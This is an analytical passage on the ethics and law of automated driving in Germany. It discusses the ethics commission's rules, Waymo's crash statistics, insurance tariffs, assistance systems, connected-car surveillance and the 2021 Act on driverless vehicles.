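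To show that driving falls below this threshold, Ratoff compared it with a drive for pleasure. In the example, driving a certain route creates ten units of risk for others, and an automated car would create two. Someone who drives the route to work instead of using the automated car adds eight units, while someone who drives it for fun instead of watching television adds all ten. If the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, as Ratoff thought obvious, then driving to work cannot either.

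The arithmetic is correct, but opponents can reject the starting point. Bhargava and Berkey accepted that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong even today. Ratoff's intuition may also reflect habits that people formed when nobody had a safer way to travel by car.

Ratoff supported the intuition with American figures for 2014, when 32,675 people died in traffic over 3,026 billion miles of driving. He gave the rate as one death per 1.08 million miles, but the correct rate is about one per 93 million. This strengthens his argument, since a single drive is far less dangerous than he stated.

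Ratoff wanted to keep drunk driving illegal, but he could not justify this if a journey's total risk determined whether it violates anyone's rights. Suppose that a drunk driver is ten times as dangerous as an average one. A five-mile drunk drive home would then add a risk of about one in two million that someone dies, whereas a sober road trip of 3,000 miles carries a risk of about one in 31,000. Ratoff explicitly allowed such road trips, so he would have to allow the short drunk drive as well.

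He could avoid this by measuring risk per mile, since by that measure drunk driving is much more dangerous than sober driving. But he would then need to explain why the threshold should lie between the two, other than that current law puts it there. He also used different measures for the two, citing the national toll for drunk driving (10,497 deaths in 2016) but the tiny risk of a single trip for sober driving. If automation prevented only a third of the deaths in his 2014 figures, it would save more people than drunk driving killed in 2016.

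Ratoff also argued that people who would reject the harm principle for the greater good would have to let the state confiscate almost all of Jeff Bezos's property if this made the world better, or imprison people who survive a suicide attempt if this reduced suicides. These examples count against a state that recognises no limits, but they do not show that the state may restrict an activity only if every instance violates someone's rights. German law does not follow such a strict principle, since it requires helmets and seat belts.

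Ratoff's conclusion concerns only the law, and he allowed that people may have a moral duty to use automated cars. The North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that such a duty would exist if the technology significantly lowered the risks that people impose on others, the possible harm were severe, no alternative were considerably better or fairer, and the burden on the user were not excessive. The case is strongest for people whose driving is unusually dangerous, such as those who drink or have certain medical conditions. A legislature could use similar criteria for a limited legal duty, which would leave most drivers free to choose.

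### Waymo's safety record

When the commission wrote its rules, nobody knew whether automated cars would become much safer than human drivers. There is now considerable evidence from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in parts of the United States. The company's published comparisons show that its cars have roughly 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

This bears on Bhargava and Berkey's fourth condition, and the difference is far larger than the 5 or 10 per cent they considered significant. But the condition concerns risk to others, and the overall figure includes injury crashes whether the victim is a pedestrian or a passenger in the taxi. Taxis also travel empty on their way to customers, which may improve their record without making anyone else safer. The difference is so large that it probably includes some benefit to third parties, but the figure does not show how much.

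If this result applied everywhere, even a careful driver with half the average rate of injury crashes would be much safer in a Waymo car, and only drivers with less than about a fifth of the average rate would be less safe. That would come close to the commission's condition that everyone should benefit, though not equally. The public may want automated cars to be safer still. In a survey cited by the North Dakota University System, 18 per cent of respondents were comfortable with automated cars that were only as safe as the average driver, while 61 per cent wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision.

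The other three conditions do not yet hold. Waymo's cars operate in limited areas, so they are not as available as ordinary cars, and Germany has hardly any Level 4 vehicles on the road. Crash statistics cannot show whether the cost is comparable. The third condition fails for many journeys, because a car confined to certain areas cannot take people everywhere they now drive.

Automated cars that are very safe on average could still fail in large numbers at once. Sparrow and Howard observed that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver. A fault in that software can take a whole fleet off the road, whereas other people can still drive when one human driver loses a licence. Today many of the stranded passengers could drive themselves. If the law forbade this, or if new cars no longer had steering wheels, they might have no comparable way to travel until the service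 resumed. A legislature that made automated driving compulsory would therefore have to keep some alternative available, such as several independent systems, good public transport or enough people who can still drive.

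## Losing the choice without a legal duty: assistance systems, full connectivity and central control

In rule 6 the commission objected both to a legal duty to use a system and to practical inescapability, where people cannot realistically refuse one. It did not define the latter term, but in part IV it described several developments that could lead to it, beginning with car insurance.

### Insurance and the price of refusing

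"Pay as you drive" insurance bases the premium on data from the car, such as distance, speed and braking. Nobody has to choose it, but the commission counted it among the "apparently voluntary schemes" (BMVI's English edition) that can undermine a free society much as inescapable state rules can.

The commission did not explain how a voluntary tariff could do this, but a simplified example shows one way. Suppose four drivers cost an insurer €200, €400, €600 and €800 a year on average, and each pays €500. The insurer offers a monitored tariff that charges each driver what they cost. The safest driver joins and saves €300. The ordinary premium for the other three rises to €600, so the €400 driver joins too. It then rises to €700, and the €600 driver joins. All four chose freely, but none can now keep their data private for €500. Real tariffs are less exact, and many people can afford to give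 up a small discount.

Insurers could put similar pressure on human driving if automated cars cause fewer crashes. But liability premiums cover harm to other people, and rule 4 does not entitle drivers to make others pay for their risks. A surcharge that matches the difference in claims costs is therefore easier to defend than one intended to push people out of driving. Even a fair surcharge, however, could leave only wealthier people able to afford the choice.

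### The driver who is too tired to drive

The commission distinguished assistance systems that remind drivers from systems that command them. A fatigue warning leaves the decision to the driver, while a car that won't start because the driver has skipped the prescribed breaks takes it away. The commission compared such a car to a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine instead of just laying it out. It concluded that people must remain free to decide whether to get into a car when overtired. BMVI's German text adds "und es startet" (and start it).

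It was less consistent about how serious the objection is. It first said only that commands should be viewed more critically and that the legislature may have to decide by weighing the interests involved. A few sentences later, it called compulsory controls incompatible with the idea of an autonomous human being, which would leave the legislature little to weigh.

The comparison with the care robot is weak because patients who refuse medicine usually harm only themselves, whereas a driver who falls asleep can kill other people. German law reflects this difference and does not leave the decision to the tired driver. Section 315c of the criminal code punishes people who drive while unfit because of a physical or mental deficiency and endanger someone's life or health or valuable property by doing so. The courts count overtiredness as such a deficiency. Even if nobody comes to harm, the driving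 licence regulations forbid people in an unsafe condition to take part in traffic unless they have made sure that they do not endanger others.

The commission's example involves a second breach of the law. The law does not prescribe breaks for private motorists, but lorry and coach drivers must rest for 45 minutes after four and a half hours of driving. The car in the example would enforce a rule the driver already has to obey.

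A better objection is that a start lock is imprecise because it measures only the length of a break. It would stop a rested driver who returned five minutes early but let an exhausted one drive after a full break. It would also stop a driver who needs to move the vehicle out of danger. These are reasons to build in an emergency release, but they do not establish a right to drive while unfit.

Lütge later accepted limits on unfit drivers. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) recommended that an automated car restrict the override when the driver's abilities are impaired, for instance by alcohol, and ask for confirmation first. They also suggested that the car ask drivers about drink and drugs before the journey and monitor them with sensors while they travel. This protects other road users better than the commission's position, but it requires collecting data about the driver's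 body.

A Level 4 car could make a start lock less of a burden by taking a tired person home. Level 3 automation would not help, because Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), requires the driver to stay alert enough to take over at any time.

### Assistance systems in new European cars

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have several assistance systems. The last of the rules in the table took effect for all new cars in July 2026.

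| System | Function | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance | Alerts the driver when the car exceeds the speed limit | Drive faster anyway, or switch it off until the next start |
| Drowsiness and distraction warnings | Alert a driver who seems tired or looks away from the road | Ignore the warning |
| Emergency braking and emergency lane keeping | Brake before a collision, or steer a drifting car back into its lane | Override them, or switch each off separately until the next start |
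| Preparation for an alcohol interlock | Provides a standard connection for a breath-test device | Drive normally, unless someone has fitted the device |
| Event data recorder | Stores data from just before, during and just after a crash | Nothing, because it has no off switch |

Speed assistance and the two warnings are reminders in the commission's sense. Emergency braking doesn't fit the commission's distinction between reminders and commands, because it acts without waiting for the driver's consent but lets the driver override it. Since the driver can override it, the commission's reason for objecting to commands hardly applies. In rule 6, the commission also singled out automated collision prevention as something a society may have to introduce.

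Drivers who dislike these systems can refuse them, but it is tedious because they have to switch them off again on every journey. The recorder is the only device in the table that drivers cannot refuse, and it has no influence on how the car drives. The regulation requires the recorder's data to be anonymised and allows authorities to use them only for accident research and analysis.

### Skills lost through disuse

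People may also lose the ability to drive. The commission observed that driving, like surgery, takes constant practice, and that people who have lost the skill through full automation can no longer act autonomously. It cited *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of practice while leaving them to handle the situations the machine cannot.

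This loss could reinforce itself, because as people drive less, they drive worse, which strengthens the safety argument for letting them drive even less. Lütge and colleagues already argued that Level 5 cars need no override, partly because the people taking control might be out of practice. For Level 4, they would allow an override only if it does not undermine the car's safety mechanisms, perhaps with a time lag. EU rules are stricter for Level 4 vehicles with a driver's seat. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, these vehicles may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary.

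The commission headed its passage on lost skills "No irreversible subjugation to technical systems" but proposed nothing to prevent it. In rule 20 it asked driving schools to teach the proper use of automated systems but said nothing about maintaining manual driving skills. A state that wanted to preserve a real choice might have to require regular manual driving practice from everyone who wants to keep a licence. That would also be a burden, but a smaller one than losing the licence.

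### Self-sufficient and connected cars

The commission described two ways to build an automated car. A self-sufficient car relies only on its own sensors and cameras and the data stored in its computer. A connected car also uses outside information. Central servers can supply current data on weather and road conditions, roadside units can send messages, and other cars can report hazards that the car's own sensors cannot detect, such as the end of a traffic jam over the brow of a hill.

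The last example shows why connection is attractive. A self-sufficient car has to approach the brow slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see, while a connected car can brake earlier. But it then depends on a message that may be wrong, late or forged. A cautious design would use messages only to slow down and never let them override the sensors.

The commission feared that connection might lead to central control of all traffic. It did not set out the steps, but they could look like this:

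1. Cars receive information, such as a warning about ice. The sender does not need to know which cars receive it.
2. Cars also report what they detect, together with their position, so that others can react.
3. An operator combines the reports on a central server and recommends speeds and routes. The recommendations improve as more cars take part.
4. The operator makes the recommendations binding. Any car that does not comply now disrupts the plan for the rest, which gives the operator a reason to exclude human drivers.

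Each step brings some benefit, but none makes the next one necessary, so a state could stop at the first. The English edition overstates the danger when it refers to the possibility that automated driving is "inextricably linked" with central vehicle control. The German verb, *einhergehen*, means only that one accompanies the other.

At the fourth step, surveillance is almost unavoidable. An operator cannot direct a car without knowing where it is, so the system produces a record of every journey. Anyone who can link the car to its owner can work out from that record where the person sleeps, prays or sees a doctor. Whoever controls the server, lawfully or not, can also stop a particular person's car or keep all cars away from a demonstration.

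In rule 13 the commission compared central control with rail and air traffic, but the comparison has limits. Signallers know where every train is, but a passenger who pays cash can remain anonymous, whereas a private car's position usually reveals where its owner is. Air traffic controllers instruct pilots, who still fly the aircraft, so traffic can be coordinated centrally without removing the person at the controls.

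### How firmly the commission rejected central control

In rule 13 the commission said nobody could yet tell whether complete connectivity and central control would be possible or useful. It called them ethically questionable "if, and to the extent that" they cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control. The German text is stricter, because it requires the system to rule out the *risk* of either.

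"Safely" in this condition more plausibly means with enough certainty for practical purposes than with complete certainty. The commission itself accepted that nobody can completely exclude attacks on connected systems. If the condition required complete certainty, no system could meet it, so central control would always be questionable and the "if" would be pointless. The words "to the extent that" also suggest that the objection weakens as protection improves.

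Rule 14, which covers attacks on automated driving in general, sets a different standard. Under this rule, automated driving is justifiable only as long as conceivable attacks and weaknesses do not cause harm that lastingly shatters public confidence in road transport. Confidence is a poor measure of harm, because the public might get used to a steady number of deaths from hacked cars, or lose confidence after a spectacular attack that injured nobody.

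The commission used firmer language in section 9 of part IV. It expected that central control could take away people's freedom to travel unobserved, and stated that gains in convenience and safety "could not then justify" the loss of freedom and autonomy. This is consistent with rule 13 because "then" limits the statement to a situation in which people have actually lost the freedom, while rule 13 concerns a risk, which good design may reduce.

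Even so, the verdict is surprising because the commission wanted a democratic process to weigh safety against freedom on the question of overruling the machine, but in section 9 it decided in favour of freedom in advance, however many lives central control might save. Someone who has lost a child in a crash could reasonably ask why travelling unobserved matters more than preventing such deaths.

The best reply is that surveillance affects everyone who travels by car, and passers-by whom the cars' cameras film, not only people who like driving. It can deter people from meeting a journalist or joining a protest, which harms even those who have nothing to hide. The commission did not make this argument or consider whether an operator could coordinate traffic without knowing who is in each car, which might save as many lives while restricting freedom much less.

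### Data sovereignty and a condition for licensing

The commission's rule 15 lets the keepers and users of vehicles decide whether to pass on their data. The German text adds *grundsätzlich*, which in legal usage means "as a rule" and so allows exceptions. The decision counts as voluntary only if people have serious and practicable alternatives. The commission wanted the state to act early, before companies created the same situation as with search engines and social networks, where people accept data collection because it has become normal.

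This is the closest the commission came to a test of whether people can avoid a technology in practice, and it can be applied to more than data. A motorist who accepts monitored insurance does so freely if an affordable unmonitored policy exists, and one who uses a robotaxi does so freely if there is another way to get to work.

Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) took a similar view in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission. They wanted car services to go beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent and let users adjust their consent over time. They also recommended industry standards that protect people without relying solely on consent. This matters for pedestrians, who cannot give consent before a car films them.

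The other remedies are technical. The German commission wanted manufacturers to deliver cars set to collect only the data needed for safety until the driver allows more. It also asked manufacturers and the state to do much more for IT security, because road traffic, like energy and health care, would become a system that a failure or cyberattack could paralyse.

However, the commission's suggestion in section 10.2 conflicts with these protections. As a condition of licensing, parliament could require that a car drive in automated mode only if it obtains certain certificates and exchanges "sufficiently pseudonymized condition data" with other vehicles and the infrastructure. A statute would then replace the driver's consent. Pseudonymised data carry a code in place of a name, and anyone who holds the key can restore the name.

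One can partly reconcile this with rule 15, which is about business models and allows exceptions. People who refused to exchange data could also still drive manually. But if manual driving became impractical, they could no longer avoid the exchange. The requirement would also rule out the self-sufficient car, which protects against surveillance better than the other design.

### Connected traffic in practice

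Some cars in Germany already exchange data of this kind. Autobahn GmbH, the state-owned motorway company, has fitted warning trailers at short-term roadworks with transmitters that warn approaching cars by short-range radio. The service follows the standards of C-Roads, a European programme that makes such messages compatible across borders. The service belongs to the first of the four steps because it works without identifying who receives the warning, and the driver decides how to react.

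Cars with the same technology also broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second, under pseudonyms that change regularly. The changes make a car harder to follow, but a network of receivers could still link the old pseudonym to the new one if only one car was on the road at the time. A journey that starts at the same house every morning can also identify a driver, even without a key linking pseudonyms to people. Whether data are "sufficiently" pseudonymised therefore depends on how many receivers there are and who can combine their records.

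Authorities can also record where cars are without connecting to them. A government bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), contained a legal basis for digital parking control, for which towns can use cars that scan number plates. The transport committee's report, Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), added a duty to log when these data are collected and deleted. The log must contain the plate or a coded version of it, the car's location and the time. This should help to expose misuse, but the log also records where people parked.

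### What German law requires of driverless vehicles

The 2021 Act on driverless vehicles, as consolidated by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a stable and protected radio link, above all to the person responsible for technical supervision, so a car cannot be completely self-sufficient. If the link fails or an intruder gains access, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place. An attacker could strand a fleet by jamming the signal, but could not steer it by jamming alone.

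The vehicle must nevertheless be able to drive without constant monitoring. It needs the supervisor's approval when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and reject it if it would endanger people. Passengers and the supervisor can both deactivate the system at any time, which makes the vehicle stop safely.

The Act requires the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle, to store thirteen kinds of data, including position, speed, times of use and commands from outside. The keeper must store them when the supervisor intervenes, when there is a crash or near miss, when the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerve, and when its operation is disrupted. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data when it needs them to monitor safety. It must delete them once it no longer needs them, and no later than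 three years after the vehicle goes out of service. This falls well short of total surveillance, but if a vehicle stays in service for ten years, the authority could keep some records for thirteen.

On paper, the Act also follows rule 15. A 2021 amendment requires manufacturers to explain privacy settings in plain language and to offer choices about how the vehicle stores and transmits data. But it gives these choices to the vehicle's keeper, while the commission had also mentioned users. The keeper of a driverless taxi is the company, so the passenger has no say under this provision.

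Few passengers are likely to become keepers. In its 2021 bill, the government assumed that private citizens would not keep such vehicles in the foreseeable future (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021). Kleemann and Arzt (2021) argued in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that someone who wants a vehicle only for personal use could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The law thus favours fleets, although it does not forbid private ownership.

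Later legal changes neither oblige anyone to use an automated vehicle nor connect all cars to a common system. A 2025 ordinance permits people to steer vehicles remotely. By May 2026 the road traffic act also accepted EU type approval for driverless vehicles in place of a German operating permit, and used the simpler term "automated" for Level 3.

### Remote supervision and central control

Technical supervision is very different from the central control that the commission feared, in which one system would continuously set the speed and route of every vehicle. A supervisor helps individual vehicles when they need it, within an officially approved area, and everyone else on the road can ignore the supervision. Remote steering is also different, since one person drives one vehicle from a distance.

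Fleets carry some of the same risks on a smaller scale. The operator knows where its vehicles are and usually who has booked them, and a hacker who broke into its servers could disrupt many journeys at once. Passengers can avoid these risks as long as they can choose another company, take a train or drive themselves. In a city where one company ran all the taxis and hardly anyone still owned a car, that company could decide when and by which route almost everyone travelled by road, even without a law imposing central control.
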